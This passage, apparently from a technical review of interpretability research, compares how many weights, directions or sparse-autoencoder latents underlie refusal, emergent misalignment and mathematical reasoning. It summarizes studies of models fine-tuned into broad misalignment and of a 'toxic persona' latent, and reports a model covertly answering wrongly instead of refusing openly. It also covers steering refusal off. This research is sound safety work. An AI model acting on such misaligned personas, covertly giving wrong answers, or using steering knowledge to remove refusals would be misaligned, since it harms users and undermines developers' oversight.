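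The number of directions needed for steering can differ from the cloud's dimension. A curved cloud can take more straight directions to describe than it has dimensions, just as a spiral staircase follows a one-dimensional path but takes three straight directions to describe. Steering along one straight direction can also move an activation out of the cloud, to values that no ordinary input produces. And most of the variation in a cloud may be unrelated to the behavior. For example, activations could vary in 30 ways with the topic and wording of a request while refusal depended on only one.

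Fine-tuning can change the dimension of a model's activations. *Less is More* (2025) estimated this dimension separately around each token's activation in RoBERTa, before and after fine-tuning on a set of dialogues. The average fell markedly for held-out dialogues of the same kind but barely changed for Wikipedia articles or Reddit comments.

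## Sparse dictionaries: how many features a behavior involves

Researchers find a steering direction by comparing prompts chosen for one behavior. To build a sparse dictionary, they instead learn a very large set of directions from ordinary text, without choosing a behavior first. They then check which of those directions a given behavior involves. The number of directions involved looks like a count of the concepts behind the behavior.

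### Why one neuron can serve several concepts

Neurons would be a simpler unit because the network already has them, but many seem to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. If a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it can give each concept a direction spread over several neurons and let the directions overlap. With two neurons, for example, three concepts could have directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a cutoff at zero removes. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but each neuron helps represent at least two of them.

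*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes this explanation. Cammarata helped find the circuit that researchers first presented as superposition, and now thinks that interpretation was wrong. In the image model InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Improving the architecture, with the same model size and training data, raised the share to at least 99%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. These audits are preliminary, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor considers. Weak activations may matter little, though. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a result from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, in which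 removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%.

If Cammarata is right, researchers could often count neurons directly. They would still need another unit for the residual stream, because its entries are not neurons and layers can write to it in any direction. Most of the dictionary results on refusal and emergent misalignment come from the residual stream.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

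The standard way to learn a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that takes in an activation vector $x$ and tries to reproduce it. An encoder gives each latent $j$ a strength $z_j$, which is zero or positive. A decoder then adds up the latents' directions $d_j$, each of length 1, in proportion to those strengths:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_j z_j d_j.$$

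ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j,$$

where the first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction and the second penalizes using many latents or using them strongly.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4.2), $b$ is zero, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reproduce the activation exactly, with strengths 3 and 4.2, so the squared error is 0 and the penalty is 0.72, for a total loss of 0.72. The third direction alone, with strength 5, gives (3, 4), so the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.5, for a total loss of 0.54. Training therefore favors the single latent, although it leaves (0, 0.2) unexplained.

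Some dictionaries limit the number of active latents more directly. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents that keeps only the 64 strongest for each token. Another design, JumpReLU, sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

### From latents to a behavior

Steering with each of 2.1 million latents and grading the answers would be impractical, so researchers first draw up a shortlist. To make theirs, Wang and colleagues ran the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning, averaged each latent's activation over the tokens, and ranked the latents by how much that average rose.

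A latent can rise without causing the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore rank latents by an estimate of their effect on the output. They collect pairs of answers that one model gave to the same prompt, one showing the behavior and one not. For an answer with loss $L$, the attribution of latent $i$ at token $t$ is

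$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. This approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the activation along $d_i$ returned to its average. They subtract the attribution for the good answer from that for the bad one, then average over prompts.

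Suppose one latent has a gradient term of −0.5 and an activation 2 above average, so its attribution is 1. Another has a gradient term of −3 but an activation only 0.1 above average, so its attribution is 0.3. Steering with the second latent would have a stronger effect, but the first contributed more to this answer. Like the SNIP score for weights, attribution extrapolates from a tiny change, so it can be inaccurate for larger ones.

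After drawing up either kind of shortlist, researchers steer with each latent's direction and measure what changes. A single latent can have a large effect. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to attention heads in which features for harm and refusal together reduced attention to the correct answer. Turning down one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The report was preliminary and the task deliberately simple, and the model withheld the answer by choosing the wrong letter instead of declining openly.

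### Persona latents in emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues applied the before-and-after method to GPT-4o. They trained their dictionary on activations from the middle layer of the base model because they hypothesized that the representations behind emergent misalignment form in pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in one area at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts.

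They ranked the latents by their average rise across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000, or about 0.05% of the dictionary. They then steered with each candidate and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. They named each latent after the texts that activate it most. One represents a toxic persona, six relate to sarcasm to varying degrees, and three relate to fiction or first-person narration.

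The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. In ordinary text, it responds most to the speech of morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost eliminating it in the one trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Something else must therefore contribute to the legal model's misalignment, unless turning the latent down further would have worked without making the answers incoherent.

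The increase in the latent's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned models in the main comparison. Activation was already clearly higher when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score stayed at zero until somewhere between 25% and 75% of the data was bad. But the latent was not very active in models that became slightly misaligned and incoherent after training on answers written by humans, so it doesn't detect every cause of misaligned answers.

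Different latents produced different kinds of misconduct. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire could increase factual errors. One latent may be enough to raise the overall score, but no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of misconduct.

Very little training reversed the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 insecure coding answers and lowered its misalignment score to 0.1% by training it on about 120 secure ones. The remaining 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. The model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code, so unrelated good examples seem mainly to stop the effects of insecure code training from spreading to other behavior.

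Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries little information, so this result supports their view that fine-tuning amplifies a persona the model already represents. The 120 examples fit the same view because they would be too few to teach a model good conduct from scratch.

### Why ten is not the full count

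All ten latents came from the list of those whose activity rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most and found several that could re-align the misaligned models when turned back up. The one that fell furthest responds most strongly to the marker that opens an assistant's answer and, in ordinary text, to explanatory writing. Turning it up brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested.

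Many of these latents produced only limited misalignment when turned down in the original model. So a latent can be enough to suppress misalignment even though its absence is not enough to cause it. Counting only the latents that cause misalignment would leave out latents of this kind.

The count also depends on how the latents are shortlisted. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared the top 100 latents by attribution with the top 100 by change in activation, using a model trained on inaccurate health information. The attribution list contained more latents that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Its top latent, which they call "provocative", raised misalignment by 53% in an aligned model. This latent is evidently not specific to emergent misalignment, because it also came first in a separate study of a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs when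 it shouldn't, where it raised that behavior by 40%.

Some researchers also select latents by hand. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) starts from the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject area, then prioritizes those whose descriptions suggest toxicity, deception, mockery, or a loss of refusal or empathy. This is a reasonable way to find promising latents, but it can miss an important latent whose description sounds innocent. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* lists one such latent, for sad news, among the ten best at restoring alignment.

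### Shared and specific refusal latents

Joad and colleagues used a dictionary to investigate why 11 types of refusal have different directions but respond to steering in nearly the same way. They measured how often each latent was active at the token just before Gemma-2-9B's answer, both when the model correctly refused and when it correctly answered a harmless request. They then ranked the latents by the difference, separately for each type of refusal.

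In each of three layers, Joad and colleagues used a dictionary of 16,384 latents and kept the top 1,000 for each of the 11 types. In the three layers, 878, 893 and 882 latents appeared in all 11 lists. The other selected latents appeared in fewer lists, and some matched a particular style or subject, such as short statements that the model doesn't understand, or legal disclaimers. Joad and colleagues interpret this as a shared core plus more specialized latents, which would explain why very different refusal directions have similar effects.

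The size of this core depends partly on the cutoff, because the core cannot be larger than the lists, which held 1,000 latents each. The lists may also include latents unrelated to refusal. Only a small fraction of a dictionary is active at any one token, so fewer than 1,000 latents may have been more active before refusals. Latents with a difference of zero would then fill the remaining places, and if the program broke ties in the same order each time, the same irrelevant latents would appear in every list. A better measure would count only latents whose difference is clearly above zero.

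The steering results are better evidence that these latents matter. Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten top-ranked latents for each type of refusal. On a test where Gemma normally refused half the requests it should refuse and half the harmless ones, adding the average at the highest strength raised these shares to 71–100% and 65–100%, respectively. Random sets of ten latents had much weaker and less regular effects. Using fewer than ten refusal latents gave unstable results, and using more added noise. Ten was therefore chosen because it worked best for steering, which is weak evidence of how many latents normally contribute to a refusal.

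Even a shared latent may not represent a single concept. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label latents based on the prompts that activated them most. GPT-4 described latent 7137 as detecting requests with missing or external content when it was given prompts from all the datasets, but as detecting requests for malware and private information when it was given only prompts about crime. Either the latent combines several concepts, or the labels reflect the prompts more than the latent.

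### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary trained on the same model may replace one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents. In a dictionary of 4,096 they found three, which responded mainly to letters in base64, to digits in base64, and to base64 that encoded ordinary text. The model was the same, so the increase from one to three reflects how finely the dictionary divides the model's activity.

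Something similar may have happened in the persona study. Four of the ten latents relate to sarcasm, and their directions are much more similar to each other than those of random latents are. A smaller dictionary might have had one latent in place of these four, reducing the count from ten to seven. OpenAI also gave almost the same name to two of the ten latents best at restoring alignment, because both respond to answers in question-and-answer text.

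Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. A latent that seems to detect words beginning with S may not activate on "short", because a latent for that word encodes its first letter instead.

The sparsity penalty can cause this. Suppose the direction for "begins with S" is (1, 0), the direction for the rest of the meaning of "short" is (0, 1), and the word's activation is (1, 1). Two latents, one along each direction, can reproduce the activation exactly with a penalty of $2\lambda$, while one latent along the diagonal, with strength $\sqrt2$, can do so with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favors the diagonal latent for "short" and leaves the "begins with S" latent inactive on that word.

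For refusal, absorption could make one mechanism look like several. For example, a latent for harmful requests might never activate on requests for malware because the malware latent also contains the direction for harm. Turning off the general latent would then leave refusals of malware intact, and a researcher might conclude that the model refuses malware through a separate mechanism. Some of the specialized refusal latents that Joad and colleagues found could be a result of absorption.

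Even the largest possible dictionary wouldn't settle how many features a behavior involves. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second dictionary on the latent directions of the first. The second dictionary split a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A narrow latent can therefore be a combination of broader ones, and there may be no dictionary size at which every latent is a basic unit.

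### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary only approximates the activation, and the remainder can affect the model's behavior. Replacing the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction tests how much is missing. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimates that with the best dictionaries of the time, this usually made the model predict the next token as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Reconstructing several layers at once could make prediction even worse.

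Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements get harder as the loss falls. A dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. The conversion to training computation is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating how loss falls with scale, and these estimates are from 2024. But they show why a low reconstruction error is not enough to establish that a list of latents is complete.

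How much the remainder matters depends on the intervention. Wang and colleagues add a latent's direction to the original activation, which leaves the remainder in place, so their steering results don't require an accurate reconstruction. In one of their tests, Joad and colleagues remove latents by setting their strengths to zero and decoding the rest, which also discards the remainder. A change in behavior could then come from losing the remainder instead of the chosen latents. Researchers can add the remainder back, but any part of the behavior it carries will survive the removal.

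### Whether a useful description has to be unique

Defenders of dictionaries accept much of this criticism. In replies to Bushnaq, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda guessed that dictionaries can be useful despite such errors, and another researcher, leogao, suggested also judging them by how well people can explain when each latent activates. On this view, a dictionary doesn't have to be the only correct one to be useful.

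The persona study supports this reply. Wang and colleagues did not know in advance to look for sarcasm or a toxic character, and the dictionary quickly led them to both. When they ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal misalignment, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. The results were also consistent across fine-tuning datasets. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) extended the search to Llama and Qwen models and released dictionaries for both, so others can check the idea outside OpenAI.

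Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew about the misbehavior, could produce it at will, and compared models separated by only a short period of training. Their success is good evidence that the latents correspond to something real in the model, but a different dictionary could yield a different number of them.

### Decomposing the weights instead

A dictionary describes the activations a network produces, but not how the weights compute them. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to divide the weights of an already trained network into mechanisms. Gao and colleagues have a similar aim, but they train new, weight-sparse transformers.

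Dan Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. It writes the complete list of weights as a sum,

$$\theta=\sum_c P_c,$$

where every component $P_c$ has as many entries as the network. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter, keeps only those, and checks whether the output stays the same. Training adjusts the components so that they add up to the original weights, so that only a few are needed for any one input, and so that each is as simple as possible.

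This takes a lot of computing resources. For a network with seven billion weights, 1,000 components would have seven trillion entries in total. The method is also sensitive to its settings, such as how many components to keep.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed both problems later that year with stochastic parameter decomposition. It divides each matrix into rank-1 pieces, which take far fewer numbers to store, and learns an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for every piece on every input. During training, it multiplies each piece by

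$$m_c=g_c(x)+\bigl(1-g_c(x)\bigr)r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from absent to full. Training lowers the importances as far as it can while keeping the output nearly unchanged. A piece therefore counts as unimportant only if the network works with any amount of it removed, alone or together with other unimportant pieces.

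The papers that introduced these methods tested them on toy networks, where the researchers knew which mechanisms to expect. That is a sensible first test, but it doesn't measure how many mechanisms are involved in refusal or emergent misalignment.

Large research teams have put less emphasis on complete decompositions. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure practical progress. Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey states that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that Anthropic needed results sooner because its models had misbehaved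 in real systems and newer ones could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more tractable. Anthropic uses them as a basis for monitoring its models in production, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

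## Whether the measures agree

The counts so far mostly come from different behaviors in different models, which makes them hard to compare. Larsen and colleagues compared three methods directly by training the same small image classifiers as lottery tickets, in random subspaces, and in subspaces built from a finished training run.

### Lottery subspaces

A lottery ticket and a random subspace both confine training to a slice of weight space. In a ticket, each dimension of the slice is a single weight, and a finished training run determines which weights to keep. In a random subspace, each dimension mixes all the weights, and no training goes into the choice. Larsen and colleagues combined the two ideas in what they call a lottery subspace, whose dimensions mix all the weights but come from training. They first train the whole network from its starting weights $w_0$ and record the path that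 the weights take. They then find the $d$ directions that account for most of the movement along this path, make them the columns of a matrix $U_d$, and train again from the start, adjusting only the $d$ numbers in $\theta$:

$$w = w_0 + U_d\,\theta.$$

The networks had between 20,500 and 272,500 weights. With only 20 to 60 dimensions, lottery subspaces matched the accuracy of ordinary training for three to five passes through the data. At these low dimensions, they did far better than random subspaces or tickets.

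This count depends heavily on the first training run. In the largest network, a ResNet-20, specifying 40 directions takes 10.9 million numbers, 40 times the number of weights in the network. The count could also be reduced to one for any task the network can learn, because the straight line from the starting weights to the trained ones passes through the trained network. A small number of trained coordinates is therefore informative about a task only if the directions were chosen without knowing the solution.

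Lottery tickets did no better than random subspaces at the dimensions where the two could be compared, except for the smallest network on CIFAR-10. Larsen and colleagues infer that the tickets gained nothing from the training information in their masks. But the comparison covered only a narrow range of dimensions. Random subspaces take a lot of computation, so the largest had 4,096 dimensions, which is 1.5% of ResNet-20's weights. The ResNet-20 tickets that worked for Frankle and colleagues kept 16.8%, or about 46,000 weights. At 1.5%, pruning can delete an entire layer, and then the network fails however well the remaining weights were chosen.

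Larsen and colleagues also produced the tickets with a method that is weak for this network. They rewound the tickets to random starting weights, while Frankle and colleagues had needed slightly trained weights. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a random subspace with 46,000 dimensions would match a good ticket of that size.

### Three behaviors side by side

For language models, the counts have to come from separate studies. The table lists them for three behaviors, and a dash marks a missing count. The second column shows what each measure counts, where "moved" means numbers that can be changed to switch the behavior on or off.

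| Measure | Question | Refusal | Emergent misalignment | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery tickets | Kept | — | — | — |
| Pruning | Removed | Wei and colleagues: under 3% of weights | Orgad and colleagues: a sparse set of weights | — |
| Intrinsic dimension | Trained | — | — | Prasad and colleagues: at most 1.49 million numbers |
| Low-rank adapters | Trained | — | Turner and colleagues: 18,944 numbers | Morris and colleagues: 13 numbers, size of gain disputed |
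| Steering | Moved | Arditi and colleagues: 1 direction | Soligo and colleagues: 1 shared direction | — |
| Sparse dictionaries | Moved | Joad and colleagues: 10 latents | Wang and colleagues: 1 latent | — |

The row for kept parts is empty. Yu and colleagues tried to find a kept set for refusal, but a model that wrote gibberish would have passed their test. A subnetwork that can refuse must also be able to write, so the kept set would consist mostly of weights needed for every response, and its size would be weak evidence about refusal.

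Some abilities may not have a small removable set either. As a control, Orgad and colleagues applied their pruning method to factual knowledge and could not separate it from the model's other abilities. The same could be true of mathematics, in which case the missing entry in the pruning row would not be small.

The two counts for training mathematics differ by a factor of more than 100,000. Part of the gap arises because the smallest adapter Prasad and colleagues tried was rank 1 on two of the attention matrices in each layer, so their search could not have returned a number like 13. They also used supervised fine-tuning of Gemma models toward a fixed training accuracy, while Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a Qwen model that already solved most of the problems. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports an even larger count, roughly ten million,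 for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A rank-1 adapter with that many trainable parameters, about 0.03% of the number in the full model, recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning, mostly on mathematical benchmarks.

### Weights that matter when removed but not when trained

Some language models have a few super weights, individual weights whose removal ruins the model. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tested on two OLMo models whether such weights are also good ones to train. In OLMo-1B, zeroing the super weights multiplied perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, by 3,663. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell to 27%, where guessing gives about 25%.

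The researchers then trained only the largest 100 to 8,192 weights and froze the rest. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell from 61% without training to about 25%. Also training each weight's neighbors, for up to 36,864 weights in total, did not help. But training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%, and a rank-8 adapter there raised it to about 69%.

Training the large weights might have worked at a lower learning rate, since all the runs used the same rate and at least one became unstable. Most of the trained weights were also probably not super weights. In five other models, zeroing weights chosen by size had no measurable effect. Still, training random weights worked when training the large ones did not, so a list of weights that matter when removed is a poor guide to which weights to train.

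### When training and steering give the same count

Training and steering agree much better, because an adapter can act as a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) tests this on models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning to questions unlike the training examples. The method extracts one direction from the vectors that a trained adapter adds at 20 tokens, then adds that direction to every input at a fixed strength. In early layers, the resulting vector matched the adapter's performance but was less consistent and generalized worse. One direction therefore accounted for much, but not all, of what the adapter did.

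*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) compares different ranks of LoRA and of ReFT, which trains a low-rank change to the activations instead of the weights. Raising the rank from 1 to 4 improved average accuracy over ten tasks in three of four comparisons for LoRA, but in only one of four for ReFT. LoRA did about as well at rank 8 as at rank 1. For these tasks, one direction per adapted part was roughly enough with either method.

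Mathematics may be an exception. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* also reports inconclusive results from steering with the directions from its reasoning adapter. The vectors had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal size of the activations, and by then the model tended to keep writing "Wait" and starting over. An adapter adds its direction in amounts that depend on the input, while a fixed vector adds the same amount everywhere. That difference probably matters little for refusal, where the model only has to do more or less of one thing, but solving a math problem takes different steps at different tokens.

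### How the search affects a count of directions

Whether researchers find a single direction that controls a behavior can depend on how they look for it. Wang and colleagues steered refusal with up to five directions, which they extracted from the differences between activations on harmful and harmless prompts using clustering, singular value decomposition, and principal component analysis. In Qwen2.5-3B, all three methods yielded a single direction that controlled safety refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, clustering and singular value decomposition also yielded one, but principal component analysis was less effective, probably because it subtracts the average difference before extracting directions, and that average is the direction Arditi and colleagues used.

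Describing the same vector differently can also give a larger count. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes a vector that makes Qwen3.5-27B misaligned and keeps only its components along $k$ chosen directions. Misalignment rises with $k$, which the paper interprets as an approximately low-rank structure. But the original vector is a single direction whatever $k$ is. The experiment measures how many of the chosen directions are needed to rebuild it, and a different set of directions would give a different number.

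With dictionaries, someone also has to decide which latents belong to the behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* describes sorting the latents that rose or fell most after misalignment training. Most had no apparent connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. That left about 30 candidates per model for steering. The same procedure can therefore yield a count of 400 latents that changed a lot, about 30 that looked relevant, or however many turn out to have an effect.

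### Converting the counts to bits

Percentages of weights, trained numbers and directions are different units, but anyone can convert them to bits by asking how long a message would have to be to specify each one. Naming a fraction $p$ of $N$ weights takes about $N\,H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For 3%, $H$ is about 0.194, so specifying which 3% of seven billion weights takes about 1.4 billion bits. The other entries in this table assume 16 bits per number.

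| What the message specifies | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which 3% of 7 billion weights to delete, for refusal | 1.4 billion |
| Which 40,000 of 8 billion weights to delete, for harmful answers | about 760,000 |
| A rank-1 misalignment adapter with 18,944 numbers | about 303,000 |
| A steering vector with 4,096 entries | about 65,000 |
| Thirteen trained numbers | 208 |
| One latent from a dictionary of 2.1 million | 21 |

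All of these messages only specify what to do with the model, so they are useless without it. A model with seven billion weights takes 112 billion bits to store at the same precision. To use the entry for the latent, the recipient also needs the dictionary. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a dictionary of 2.1 million directions takes about 140 billion bits, more than the model. Having the dictionary reduces the bits needed to specify one of its directions from thousands to 21.

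The table also leaves out the search, which can make a count look too small or too large. The 208 bits for the 13 numbers don't include the many rounds of training it took to find them. The refusal mask takes 1.4 billion bits to list, but anyone with the model can recompute it from the calibration examples and a short program that scores the weights. Sending only the examples and the program would take far fewer bits. Likewise, someone with the two sets of prompts can recompute a steering vector by subtracting averages.

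Full precision also exaggerates the cost of a vector. Pointing to within a cosine similarity $c$ of a target direction in $d$ dimensions takes only about

$$\frac d2\log_2\frac{1}{1-c^2}$$

bits. With 4,096 dimensions and a similarity of 0.9, that is about 4,900 bits. Removing such an approximate direction would still remove 81% of the signal along the true one. The 65,000 bits are therefore an upper limit, and so is every other entry in the table.

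### A rigorous use of the bit count

In learning theory, researchers use such counts to prove how well a trained model will do on new problems. If a short message can specify the change made by training, the change has little room to store individual answers, so good performance on many training problems must mostly carry over to new ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this idea to derive a guarantee for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Verifiable rewards are those that a program can check, such as whether a final answer is right.

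Let $\hat R$ be the accuracy on $m$ training problems, with $n$ sampled answers each, and let $C$ be the length in bits of the message that specifies the update. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the accuracy $R$ on new problems from the same source satisfies

$$R \;\ge\; \hat R-\Bigl(1+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Bigr)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

To make $C$ small, they first trained a teacher model with an ordinary rank-64 adapter, then a student with TinyLoRA, using 16 numbers in each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in all. The student generated its own answers, and they trained it to match the teacher's probabilities at every token. They then rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values and compressed the result. The compressed messages ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for database queries.

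For mathematics, the message had 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems. With 64 answers per problem and $\delta=0.05$, the formula subtracts 8.6 percentage points. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems lowers the guarantee by about two more. A rank-1 LoRA adapter with three million numbers, coded with the same number of bits per number, would need a message of about 5.8 million bits. The formula would then subtract about 240 points and guarantee nothing. Across four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's.

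Under Zhu and colleagues' rule, the message can leave out anything fixed before training, including the frozen model, the directions that TinyLoRA takes from it, and the seed for the random matrices. The search adds no bits either, even though it involved a much larger adapter, because the guarantee holds for every possible message at once. They tried ten different numbers of rounding levels and added four bits to each message to account for that choice. Published counts of heads, neurons and latents rarely include such an adjustment.

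The rule requires the frozen model to be independent of the training problems, which come from existing datasets, some of them public. If Qwen's developers had already trained the model on some of these problems, the guarantee would not strictly hold.

Morris and colleagues attribute the success of reinforcement learning with such small adapters to the small amount of information in a reward. But the student in this experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities at every token, a much richer signal than a reward, and its training reward was 10% higher than when Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning. In both cases the model learned from text it had written itself. This supports the alternative explanation that a tiny update can succeed because the text is familiar to the model, although 3,984 numbers is far more than 13.

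### Updates for safety and usefulness share their main directions

The bit counts measure how much information it takes to specify a change, but not whether a change for safety is separate from other changes. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such a separation in five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took the update that turns a base model into an aligned one and found the main directions it writes to in each weight matrix. If these directions are specific to safety, a later harmful update should lie along them more than a harmless one.

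Fine-tuning the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers produced updates with the same share of their size along the alignment directions, and that share was no larger than for random directions. But keeping only the part of an update along the alignment directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harmful answers.

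They also trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples to test whether a filter could remove the harm. In the largest Qwen model, this training raised accuracy on school mathematics from 74% to 81%, and the average harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 5. Removing the alignment directions from the update lowered both scores. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced mathematics accuracy more and harmfulness at about the same rate.

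Finally, they compared the updates with each other. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the main directions of two updates, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions and the numerator adds up the squared entries of the matrix. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. All pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. The harmful and useful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. In models trained specifically for safety, the useful update was closer to the safety update than the harmful one was.

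*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) seems to contradict this, but it compares safety updates with the model's original weights, not with other updates. It reports that safety updates trained with LoRA are nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the original weights, with similarities typically below 0.1, compared with over 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Two updates can both be nearly perpendicular to those directions and still share directions with each other. Chance alone also produces nearly perpendicular directions, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

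### Whether this conflicts with one-dimensional control

Changing a model's activations along a single direction can turn refusal on or off, but Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace specific to safety.

On one reading there is no conflict, because the experiments measure different things. Overlap between updates depends only on where they write, and ignores when they write there and with which sign. Suppose safety training adds the first of these matrices to a small part of a weight matrix, and mathematics training adds the second:

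$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices write to the same two output directions, so their overlap is 1. But as lists of four weights they are perpendicular, so someone who knew the first could remove it without affecting the second. An update that made the model harmful by subtracting the first matrix would also have an overlap of 1 with the safety update. The experiments are therefore evidence against filtering updates by output direction, as several proposed defenses do, but not against every way of separating them.

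Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations, and again found no separate region for harmful prompts. In some models, activations for harmful prompts overlapped more with those for useful prompts than with those for another set of harmful prompts. But this test could easily miss a single direction. It compares the directions that account for most of the activations' size, and these mostly reflect topic, wording and what all prompts share. If two sets of prompts each have 100 main directions, sharing one more or one fewer changes the overlap by only 0.01.

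Nadaf applied a similar overlap measure to the differences in activations between reckless and careful speakers. The directions from four unrelated subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Their shared core had an overlap of only 0.18 with a core for writing style and 0.10 with one for topic. So at least for the persona behind emergent misalignment, contrasting activations reveals a mostly distinct structure that the raw activations might not.

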